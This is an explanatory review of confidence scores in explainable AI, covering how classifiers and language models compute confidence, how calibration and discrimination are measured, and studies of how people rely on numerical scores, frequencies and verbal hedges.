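# Confidence scores in explainable AI: stating certainty in numbers, in words, and with or without reasons

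## What a confidence score is and how it is computed

A confidence score is a number attached to one output of an AI system, meant to indicate how likely that output is to be correct. A medical classifier might label a scan "benign" with a score of 0.87, and a chatbot might answer a history question and add "90% sure". Wrong answers usually look just like right ones, so designers show the score to help users decide which outputs to accept and which to check. This practice is part of explainable AI, the branch of research that tries to make AI systems understandable to their users. Some researchers in the field favour showing a number, others favour words, and a third group holds that neither helps much unless users also learn why the system is certain or unsure.

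A confidence score describes a single prediction, while accuracy describes a system's record over many cases. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) stress this difference because a high accuracy figure can make people trust a system more without helping them pick out the predictions they should doubt. Picking those out requires a score that varies from case to case.

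### One prediction, four displays

Zhang and colleagues used a model that predicts from a person's age, occupation and other details whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Suppose such a model predicts "above $50,000" for one person and gives that label a probability of 0.80. A designer could show this in at least four ways.

The plainest confidence score is a percentage, such as "80%", which estimates the chance that a prediction is right. If a model predicts that a person earns at least a given amount, that one case cannot confirm or refute the score, because the person either earns that much or does not. Only a long run of predictions can test the score.

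Stating confidence as a frequency makes explicit that the score describes performance over many cases. Zhang and colleagues told their users that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on individuals similar to the one in question, where N was the probability multiplied by ten and rounded. Here N is 8, as it would be for a probability of 0.76 or 0.84. The wording doesn't define "similar", so a user might picture people of the same age and job, but the figure concerns cases to which the model gives about the same score.

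The label "high confidence" means only that the score passed a cut-off somebody chose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses two cut-offs to sort scores into low, medium and high. A user who does not know the cut-offs cannot tell a score of 0.80 from one of 0.99.

The last form is the hedge, a word or phrase that signals a degree of certainty, as in "this person probably earns above $50,000". A hedge has no fixed value. Studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) show that people use and read the word "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Researchers who need a number for a hedge can average human readings. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled such averages for 115 expressions, with "impossible" at 0, "toss-up" at 0.50 and "definite" at 0.99. When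 an answer contains several hedges, they average the values.

### Scores from a classifier

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier first computes a raw number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. With three labels and logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the powers are about 7, 2 and 1. They add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

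The usual confidence score is the largest of these, here 0.70. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define confidence this way in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. According to Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, several other scores come from uncertainty sampling, in which a learning program picks the examples it is least certain about and asks a person to label them.

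One alternative is the margin, the gap between the top two labels: 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. A small margin means that two labels are in close competition. Another is entropy, which takes in the whole list:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

For the example, this gives 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Unlike the other two measures, entropy rises as certainty falls. It is zero when one label has all the probability, and with three labels it peaks at ln 3, about 1.10 nats, when all are equally likely.

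The measures can conflict. If the probabilities change to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, the top-class probability stays at 0.70, but the margin rises to 0.55, which indicates more certainty, and entropy rises to 0.82, which indicates less. This conflict cannot occur with only two labels, because each probability determines the other.

The choice of measure matters when the score is shown to users, because only the top-class probability is in the units they expect. A margin of 0.50 does not mean a 50% chance of being right, and an entropy of 0.80 means nothing to most people. Even for the top-class probability, softmax guarantees only that the numbers add up to one, so developers have to check whether labels with a score of 0.70 are right 70% of the time.

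### Four sources for a language model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a short list of labels. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers get a confidence score from the model in four main ways.

The first uses those token probabilities directly. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a method called *Logit*, which multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.65. Each extra token lowers the product, so long answers score low just because they are long. A common remedy is to take the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of the product, or 0.87. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) includes this among its methods.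 Multiple-choice questions are easier, because Steyvers and colleagues can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to one, using the language model as a classifier.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that, outside multiple choice, token probability measures uncertainty about wording, while the user cares about the claim. If a model splits its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", each string may score below 0.4 even though all three give the same correct answer. Adding up the probabilities of all the paraphrases would fix this, but nobody can list every paraphrase of a complex claim.

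The second source avoids the problem by asking a yes-or-no question. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting score P(True). The model first answers a question. It is then shown the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability it gives to "True". If "True" gets 0.72, "False" gets 0.08 and other tokens get the rest, rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives 0.90. In one variant, the prompt also lists several other answers sampled from the model for comparison. Kadavath and colleagues note that the model has no explicit way to tell text it wrote from text somebody else supplied, even though the method is called self-evaluation. They also define P(IK), for "I know", as the probability that the model will get a question right, before it has proposed an answer.

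The third source is agreement across repeated samples, often called self-consistency. The developer asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and uses the share of samples that give the most common answer as the score. If seven out of ten answers match, the score is 0.7. The scale is coarse when there are few samples. With two, the score can only be 0.5 or 1.

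Free-form answers have to be grouped by meaning before they can be counted. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then compute entropy over the groups instead of the strings. In the version that uses only counts, ten samples that fall into groups of seven, two and one have an entropy of 0.80 nats, the same as in the classifier example. In their illustration, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Sampling exposes this kind of arbitrary error, but not an error the model makes every time, such as a popular misconception learned in training, because the samples all agree.

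The fourth source is stated confidence, which the model writes out as text when asked. A prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) presents the question and the model's answer and requests a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"), which is divided by 100 to give the score. Other prompts request the answer and the number together, or several candidate answers with a probability for each. The model can also state its confidence in words, and Lin and colleagues treat "61%" and "medium confidence" as two forms of the same thing. The method works with any model that produces text, but the stated confidence is also generated text, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the model's token probabilities.

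Developers can also combine stated confidence with agreement between samples. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) average the stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer, then average the result with the agreement score. If four of five samples agree, with stated confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, their average confidence is 0.85, the agreement score is 0.80, and the combined score is 0.825.

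The choice of method often depends on access and computation. Token probability and P(True) require the model's internal probabilities, which a provider may not release. Agreement needs only the text, but every sample is another full run of the model, which takes a lot of computation when each run includes long reasoning. None of the four methods distinguishes an ambiguous question from one the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and how well each tracks correctness varies with the model and the task.

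### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two quite separate respects. Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of correct answers. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, a system has perfect calibration if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

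Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever the absolute numbers.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Since exact scores seldom repeat often enough to count, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. In each bin *m* they compare the share of correct answers, accₘ, with the average confidence, confₘ. They then average the gaps, giving each bin weight according to the number of answers in it, nₘ, out of *n* in all:

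ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Zero is perfect. Take an invented system that has answered ten questions, seven of them correctly, with ten bins of equal width:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
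| All | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | | **0.18** |

The ECE is 0.18. The scores are too low in the top and bottom rows and too high in the middle one, but ECE does not show this because it ignores the direction of each gap. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With two bins split at 0.5, the eight answers in the upper bin have an average confidence of 0.85 and 75% of them are correct, so the ECE falls to 0.10 for the same answers. Papers use different bins, so their ECE figures are not always comparable. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses twenty bins of equal width.

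For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph that nobody needs in order to understand the number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

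AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (correct answers × wrong answers)

An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The table has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The four correct answers at 0.90 score higher than all three wrong ones, which gives 12 wins. The two correct answers at 0.80 each score higher than one wrong answer and tie with the other two, which adds 2 wins and 4 ties. The correct answer at 0.40 ties once and loses twice. Each tie counts as half a win, so 14 wins and 5 ties give an AUROC of 16.5 / 21, or about 0.79.

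Now suppose another system gives the same ten answers but attaches "70%" to every one. All ten fall into a single bin, where average confidence and the share correct are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero and calibration is perfect. Yet all 21 pairs are ties, so AUROC is 10.5 / 21 = 0.5. The user learns that about three in ten answers are wrong, but not which ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions this degenerate case as a reason to report both ECE and AUROC.

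Halving every score in the table produces the opposite failure. The answers stay in the same order, so AUROC remains 0.79, but the ECE rises to 0.32. A developer can often fix this afterwards by checking the scores against known answers and rescaling them, but rescaling that preserves the order cannot fix a score that ranks answers badly.

Some researchers prefer a single measure that reflects both properties, such as the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The system in the table scores 0.192 and a constant confidence of 70% scores 0.210, so the system does slightly better despite its worse calibration.

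The property a user needs depends on the decision. Someone with time to check three answers out of ten needs only a ranking to choose which three. A doctor who will act only if the chance of error is below 5% needs the number itself to be right.

### Reliance and trust calibration

Calibration and discrimination describe the score, but not whether the person reading it responds sensibly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on the AI's output. For example, a person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

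Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) measures reliance with two rates, how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A user of the system in the table who accepts every answer with a score of 0.80 or more would accept six of the seven correct answers but catch only one of the three wrong ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.90 would catch all three errors but also reject three correct answers. The constant 70% doesn't allow this choice, because any cut-off accepts either every answer or none.

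How often people agree with an AI is a poor substitute for these two rates. A user who accepts every answer from a highly accurate system will do well, but Raees and Papangelis observe that this is compliance. Agreement also includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the AI. Most of the 22 studies in their review therefore use a sequential design, which can record a person's own answer before the AI's advice appears and their final answer afterward.

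Trust calibration means relying on the AI more in the cases where it is more likely to be right. The idea comes from research on industrial automation. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) recounts that this research aimed to help operators decide when to rely on their tools. In that field, trust counts as appropriate when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Calibrating trust is different from raising it. A display that makes people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

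Trust calibration is a property of a person's behaviour, while calibration is a property of the system's scores, and one does not guarantee the other. Zhang and colleagues test whether people trust the AI more when its confidence is higher. This is trust calibration only if answers with higher confidence are more often correct, and they checked that their models' probabilities matched the outcomes before showing them to anyone. If scores don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones, a user who follows them will rely on the system more in some cases than in others for no good reason.

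## The case for showing a numerical score

Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions mostly treat the confidence score as a standard feature. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) call it "widely agreed" that a model should communicate its confidence when it advises on a high-stakes decision, even though people often struggle to use the number. This agreement rests partly on convenience and partly on an argument about how to decide well when an answer may be wrong.

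### Why scores are so common

A classifier usually computes a probability for every label before it picks one, so the score already exists when a designer decides whether to display it. Correcting a badly calibrated score also takes little computation. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, note that developers can fit a correction to any neural network after training, whereas networks designed from the start to measure uncertainty need repeated sampling or heavy retraining. One such correction cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of their skin cancer classifier from 0.11 to 0.06, though they measured this on only 50 images and used the same 50 to choose among five corrections. A language model's score also takes little computation to produce, unless it comes from repeated samples.

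A numerical score also has the same form whichever model produces it. A decision tree that predicts heart disease and a neural network that sorts photographs can both output a number between 0 and 1, so the same display works for both. An explanation would have to refer to blood pressure in one case and to parts of a picture in the other.

Software can also act on a numerical score. In selective prediction, a model withholds its answer when confidence falls below a cut-off, and in algorithmic triage, a program sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the model. Overall accuracy can't be used to select these cases, because it is the same for every case. Programs can also combine a model's confidence score with a person's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) did this for image classification in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, using a formula that allows for the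 different ways people and algorithms express confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* extends the method to language models and estimates from data how closely the two sets of judgements are correlated. All of these programs need numbers, so someone would have to convert a hedge such as "probably" into a number before they could use it.

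### An early version in MYCIN

Developers have wanted numerical certainty scores that software can use since at least the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. Its several hundred if-then rules came from medical experts, who tended to say that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. The developers therefore attached a certainty factor to most rules, from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). According to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

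MYCIN used certainty factors to guide its own reasoning as well as to inform the doctor using it. When two rules with positive factors *x* and *y* supported the same conclusion, the program combined them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so factors of 0.4 and 0.5 gave 0.7. It treated anything at or below 0.2 as unknown, which helped it avoid asking the doctor needless questions.

The 1984 chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains why MYCIN's developers kept to a single number. They had considered a sounder method, but it would have required experts to supply two or more estimates for every rule. With only one number, a factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability by a fairly definite 20%, or that the expert suspected a link and was only 20% sure of it. Experts had no way to record their doubt about a factor. Some factors also reflected the danger of overlooking an organism.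 The developers gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so that MYCIN would not neglect it when choosing a treatment.

In 1979, two members of the team tested how much the exact numbers mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every factor rounded to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.1 or 0.2, the recommended therapy never changed. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the therapy changed in only three, probably because one drug works against many organisms. The precision a score needs depends on the decision it is used for.

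### Setting a threshold from costs

Unlike MYCIN's factors, a calibrated score leaves cost out, and this allows each user to put in their own. Suppose that checking an answer costs 10, that accepting a wrong answer costs 100, and that a check always uncovers the error. Accepting an answer with confidence *p* then costs, on average,

100 × (1 − *p*).

Suppose checking an answer costs 10 and accepting a wrong one costs 100. The expected cost of accepting an answer with confidence *p* is then 100 × (1 − *p*). This is 5 at 95% confidence, so the user should accept the answer, and 20 at 80%, so the user should check it. The two costs are equal at *p* = 0.90, and the user should check every answer below that. For a check that costs *c* and an error that costs *L*, the threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*.

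The rule can be tried on the invented system from the previous section, which gave a score of 0.90 to four answers (all correct), 0.80 to four (two correct) and 0.40 to two (one correct):

| Policy | Answers checked | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 3 | 300 |
| Check everything | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Check below 90% | 6 | 0 | 60 |

The saving depends on how good the scores are. The constant "70%" from the same section saves nothing, because its user will check everything and pay 100. If the original system gave 0.95 to the four answers now at 0.80, the user would accept two errors, check two answers and pay 220, which is more than checking everything. This assumes that users take scores at face value. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that, with practice, people learn to correct for scores that are too high, too low or even reversed.

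A numerical score lets different users apply different thresholds, which a label such as "high confidence" does not. If a check costs 10 and catches every error, and an error costs 100, the check is worth making when the score is below 90%. That threshold rises to 99% if an error costs 1,000 and falls to 50% if it costs 20. It also depends on how good the check is. If the check catches only half of all errors and an error costs 100, the threshold is 80%.

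Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove a more general version for decisions with two options, such as whether to treat a patient. The best policy is a cut-off on the AI's confidence, which depends on the payoffs and on how confident the person already was. Their formula gives the same 90% when the options are accepting or checking an answer at the costs above. The proof requires "perfect alignment", which means that if the person and the AI are both more confident of an outcome in one group of cases than in another, the outcome must be at least as likely in the first group. Without this condition, a person who sensibly trusts high scores more than low ones may never reach the best decisions, even if the scores are calibrated. In a card game study with 703 people, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that equally well-calibrated scores helped more when they were closer to perfect alignment (*Human-Alignment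 Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, 2025).

### What happened when people saw scores

The threshold argument is about an ideal user. In two experiments that shaped much of the later debate, Zhang and colleagues tested whether showing real users a score makes them follow the AI more when its confidence is high, and whether their decisions then improve.

The first experiment had 72 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They did the same task as the model in the previous section, predicting income from 1994 US census data. Each profile listed eight facts about a person, including marital status. Each fact had a hint next to it, showing how many people out of ten with that attribute earned above $50,000. The hint for executives and managers, for example, was 5.

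The hints were meant to bring amateurs closer to the model's level. In an earlier experiment on detecting deception, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. With a gap that wide, anything that makes people trust the AI more will improve their results, whether or not it helps them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

Participants practised on 20 profiles before working through 40 more. In each trial they made their own prediction, saw some information about the AI's prediction, and chose which of the two to submit. They earned 5 cents for a correct final answer, lost 2 cents for a wrong one, and learned the right answer before the next trial. The experimenters divided the AI's confidence into five bands between 50% and 100% and drew eight profiles from each. This made hard cases much more common than usual, so the AI was right only 75% of the time, compared with 84% on ordinary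 test data. Well-calibrated scores should result in 75% accuracy on this sample, since the midpoints of the five bands average 75%. The participants' own predictions were 65% accurate.

There were eight groups of nine people, which covered every combination of three choices:

- The AI's confidence score was either visible or hidden.
- The AI's prediction was either visible or hidden. Participants who could not see it had to decide blind whether to hand the case over.
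- The model either used all eight facts or lacked marital status, and in the second case participants knew that they had information the AI did not.

The main measure of trust was how often people switched to the AI's prediction after disagreeing with it or, in the blind groups, how often they handed the case over. People who saw scores switched more often overall (p = .035), almost entirely because of cases with scores above 80%. Between 50% and 80%, the scores made little difference, and below 60% people who saw them seemed to trust the AI slightly less than people who didn't. Without scores, switching stayed at about the same level in every band. The scores had this effect even in the blind groups. Knowing that the AI lacked data on marital status made no significant difference, which was reasonable, because the reduced model was only one percentage point less accurate.

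The scores improved trust calibration, but the final answers were about as accurate with them as without them. Zhang and colleagues had expected people to improve accuracy when the AI's confidence was low, but found no sign of it. Other researchers have not always found the effect on trust. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that confidence scores barely changed people's trust, while the model's stated and observed accuracy did change it.

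The second experiment replaced the score with a local explanation. Nine new participants did the same task and saw the AI's prediction with a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to it. Orange bars showed facts that pointed to an income above $50,000, and blue bars showed facts that pointed to one below. The Shapley method, which divides a prediction among the facts used to make it, determined the length of each bar. Zhang and colleagues compared these nine people with two groups from the first experiment, one that had seen scores and one that had seen only predictions.

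The explanations did not help people calibrate their trust. People who saw the charts switched about equally often at every level of confidence, much like people who saw only the prediction (p = .66) and less often than people who saw scores (p < .001). Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, and if anything it was lower with explanations. Readers could have worked out the AI's confidence by comparing the total lengths of the orange and blue bars, since nearly equal totals mean low confidence, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is not obvious to people without training in machine learning. Many readers may have judged the prediction by whether the main reason looked sensible. Marital status was often the main reason, and it looked equally sensible whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

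The experiment had nine people in each group and tested only one chart design, so it provides little evidence about explanations in general. It does show that people can miss the information in a score even when a chart contains it.

### Why accuracy did not rise

Zhang and colleagues suggest there was no gain because the same cases were hard for both people and the model. When the model's confidence was high, people had usually reached the same answer already, so there were few disagreements to settle. When its confidence was low, people's own predictions were no better than the model's.

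In their data, people were less accurate than the AI in all five confidence bands, including the lowest. The task had two possible answers, so whenever a person and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right, and the AI must have been right in most of the disagreements within each band. Someone who knew only the score should therefore have followed the AI every time, even when its confidence was 55%, which would have produced 30 correct answers out of 40 on average, compared with 26 for people working alone. Shared difficulty may explain why people had no advantage on the hard cases, but the AI's lead in every band is enough to explain why the score couldn't help them choose between their own answer and the AI's. The score would have helped only someone who could also recognise particular cases in which they knew better than the AI.

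This result does not refute the threshold argument, which depends on having a check more reliable than the AI. When the AI's confidence was low, Zhang's participants could use only their own guesses, which were less accurate than the AI's, whereas a radiologist may be able to order another scan.

The experiment also had little chance of detecting an improvement. By following the AI every time, people would have answered four more of the 40 questions correctly than they did alone, and participants without scores were already gaining some of those four by switching to the AI's answer. With 36 people with scores and 36 without, an average gain of one answer could easily have gone undetected.

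In the skin cancer study by Cao and colleagues, people and the AI did not always fail on the same cases. Fifty people without medical training judged 15 images of skin lesions, first alone and then with the AI's suggestions. People scored 53% alone and 67% with the AI's help, while the AI itself scored 80%, or 12 of 15. Before seeing the AI's suggestions, however, 86% of participants had correctly judged one of the three images it got wrong, and 74% had correctly judged another. If they had kept their first answers on those three images and followed the AI on the rest, they would have scored about 91%.

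The AI's raw confidence scores would not have helped participants find the mistakes they could fix. Its confidence was 0.94 on the mistake that most people had avoided and 0.82 on the next. It was lowest, at 0.64, on the third, which 88% of people had also made and which was the only one they could not fix. As Zhang and colleagues suggest, shared errors can remove the benefit of combining two judgements. Different errors do not guarantee a benefit either, because participants also rejected correct suggestions, some of them made with high confidence.

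Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, report the same pattern when a formula combines the human and AI judgements. The combination beat the better partner by 4.2% when their errors overlapped little, and had no significant advantage when they overlapped a lot. This is weak support, because their formula for the overlap threshold contradicts their explanation of it. Displaying a score may also make the two judgements less independent, since *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's self-confidence drifts toward the confidence the AI displays.

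### Percentages and frequencies

Zhang's participants saw scores as frequencies ("correct 8 times out of 10") rather than percentages, which may have affected the result. Cao and colleagues compared the two formats by dividing 50 participants into four groups, which saw no score, a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency. Only the group that saw frequencies switched to the AI more often when its confidence was higher (p < .001). In the two groups that saw percentages, switching had no detectable relation to confidence.

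Even the frequencies did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong and a participant had first given the correct answer, participants switched to the wrong one in 8 of 18 cases without a score and in 12 of 21 with frequencies, a difference that chance could easily explain. People in the frequency group also did not feel that they understood the AI's uncertainty any better. Each group had only about a dozen members, most of them young and well educated, and nobody received feedback between images that might have taught them how far to trust the numbers.

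A larger study found that percentages do affect people. Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, asked 86 people to imagine living in a retirement village where an AI predicts which residents are at risk of coronary heart disease. For each of four residents, participants made their own guess, read the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept the prediction. They then learned how confident the AI was and rated the prediction again. One group read that the AI was "90% confident". Another read the same percentage with a count, such as 180 correct predictions out of 200. A third group saw both versions, one after the other.

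The size of the percentage mattered more than the format. In the two groups that saw one format each, a confidence of 90% raised the rating by 0.50 points on average, and 65% lowered it by 0.25, although 65% is well above chance. The format made a negligible difference, and people in these groups rated the two formats about equally as additions to the explanation. The third group saw both formats. When asked which would help them make a better decision, they chose the count in 90 of 116 responses and the plain percentage in 10. This preference is hard to interpret because the count always came second and included the percentage plus extra information.

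Several differences between the studies could explain why percentages had an effect in only one. Zukerman and Maruf used two values 25 points apart, whereas most of the scores in the skin cancer study were high. Zukerman and Maruf also measured willingness to accept a prediction on a seven-point scale, which can register a smaller change than a decision to switch. Neither study shows that one format leads to more correct decisions. Zukerman and Maruf could not test this, because they invented the confidence levels instead of calculating them from the AI's record.

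*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage than as the equivalent frequency, and that "10 in 200" seems riskier than "1 in 20". A designer who changes a score's format may therefore change how people react to it without changing its meaning. The paper recommends giving both the percentage and the frequency, as Zukerman and Maruf did in their longer version.

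### Ranges

A count also shows how much evidence there is. Both 18 out of 20 and 180 out of 200 are 90%, but the smaller record is much easier to achieve by luck. A standard 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 70% to 97% in the first case and from 85% to 93% in the second. Participants in Zukerman and Maruf's study seemed to notice the difference. Among those who saw only the version with counts, records of 200 cases raised acceptance by 0.43 points and records of 20 lowered it by 0.23, though the effect disappeared in the group that saw both formats.

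A designer could instead print a range, as in "90%, and probably between 70% and 97%". Users could then tell a firm estimate from a shaky one, which MYCIN's experts could not. The range would not change the threshold rule for a single answer, because the average loss from accepting it depends only on the best estimate of the chance of error. A range is useful when a person can wait for more data or is deciding how far to rely on a new system. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Zukerman and Maruf tested ranges, so their results don't show whether ordinary users would read them correctly.

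### Which cases a frequency counts

A frequency is always calculated over a set of cases, called the reference class. For Zhang's "individuals similar to this one", the class was actually the cases with about the same score. Zukerman and Maruf instead chose theirs by personal attributes, so "residents like you" meant residents with the same age, blood pressure and level of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood.

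The choice of which patients to count can reverse a decision. Suppose a system gave a score of 0.90 to 200 patients and was right about 180 of them, so it was perfectly calibrated at that score. It was right about 141 of the 150 patients under 70 (94%), but only 39 of the 50 older patients (78%). For a patient of 76, both "180 out of 200" and "39 out of 50" are true. If a check costs 10 and an error costs 100, the prediction is just reliable enough to accept at 90% but should be checked at 78%.

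A class can be too narrow to be useful. Matching patients on blood pressure, smoking and diabetes as well as age might leave only five people, and being right about four of them is very weak evidence of the model's accuracy. With enough attributes, every patient is unique and there are no similar cases to count. The choice of attributes depends on what affects the model's errors, so it can't be settled by calculation.

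Careless wording can misrepresent a score. Cao and colleagues translated a calibrated score of 72% for "benign" into a statement that, of 100 samples like the one on screen, the model would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would really be benign. This applies the 72% twice. If the 100 samples are images with the same score, the model calls all of them benign, and about 72 are. If they are images that merely look similar, the score alone doesn't determine how many the model would call benign. A clearer display would specify the group of images it counts, for example "of 100 earlier images that received about this score, 72 were benign".

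## The case for stating certainty in words

People who are unsure of an answer usually say something like "I think so" or "it's probably the second one" rather than give a percentage, and some researchers want AI systems to do the same. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues argue that users will find a system's statements intuitive and trustworthy only if it imitates, at least to some degree, how people express uncertainty. They reviewed 53 papers on language models that state their own certainty, and criticize most of them for using only numbers.

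### Arguments for hedging

A hedge fits into a conversation with a chatbot more easily than a score does. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that users do not usually ask for a confidence score. A chatbot can include a hedge in its answer without being asked, and doing so requires neither repeated samples nor access to token probabilities.

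It is less clear that users prefer words. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which speakers tended to prefer words and listeners numbers. Someone reading a chatbot's answer is the listener, so this tendency counts against verbal hedges. In medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can do great harm, even speakers tend to prefer numbers.

*Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* (2019) describes the earlier research as inconclusive and proposes that people use words for gaps in their own knowledge and numbers for outcomes that vary from case to case. If so, a hedge would suit a chatbot that is unsure of a date, and a percentage would suit a classifier with a long record of similar cases.

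Numbers can also suggest more precision than a system has. Ulmer and colleagues explain that listeners take round numbers as approximate, so a speaker can round 52 to "50" without misleading anyone, but saying "52" when the figure is 50 would seem misleading. A chatbot that writes "87% sure" therefore seems to have measured something. "Fairly sure" doesn't give that impression, and it is easier to understand for people who are bad with numbers.

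This argument works better against unnecessary digits than against numbers in general, since a designer can print "about 90%" or a range. Putting a poor estimate into words doesn't improve it. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, people are overconfident when they put numbers on their own judgements. They might be just as overconfident if they said "almost certain" instead of "95%", but it would be harder to prove.

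A hedge can be attached to the exact claim it concerns, and this is the advantage of words that is hardest to match with a score. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, stands about 330 metres high and probably needs new paint every seven years." If its confidence in the three claims is 95%, 95% and 60%, and errors in them are independent, the chance that the whole sentence is right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 54%. A score of 54% would make the reader doubt all three claims, whereas "probably" casts doubt only on the claim about repainting. A designer could put a percentage after each claim, but few people would want to read a page written that way.

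Software that sorts or filters answers still needs numbers, so Tao and colleagues built a small program that converts hedges into scores. They had four language models write 40,000 hedged expressions at five levels of confidence, sampled 10,000 of these, and paid people to rate how confident each one sounded from 0 to 100, with five ratings per expression. They trained the program on some of the ratings to predict an expression's average rating, then tested it on expressions left out of training. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5, a much larger model that they simply asked for ratings.

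However, Tao and colleagues kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. They first identified raters who reliably followed the instructions, then discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from those raters' average for the same level of confidence. Many of the discarded ratings were no doubt careless, but some probably came from people who understood the words differently, and a program tested without their ratings will look more accurate than it is.

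### What the words mean to people

The main objection to hedges is that people read the same word as different numbers. The standard reference, *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), compared the average numbers people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies, with participants including students, doctors and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz concluded that it might be possible to give the expressions official meanings.

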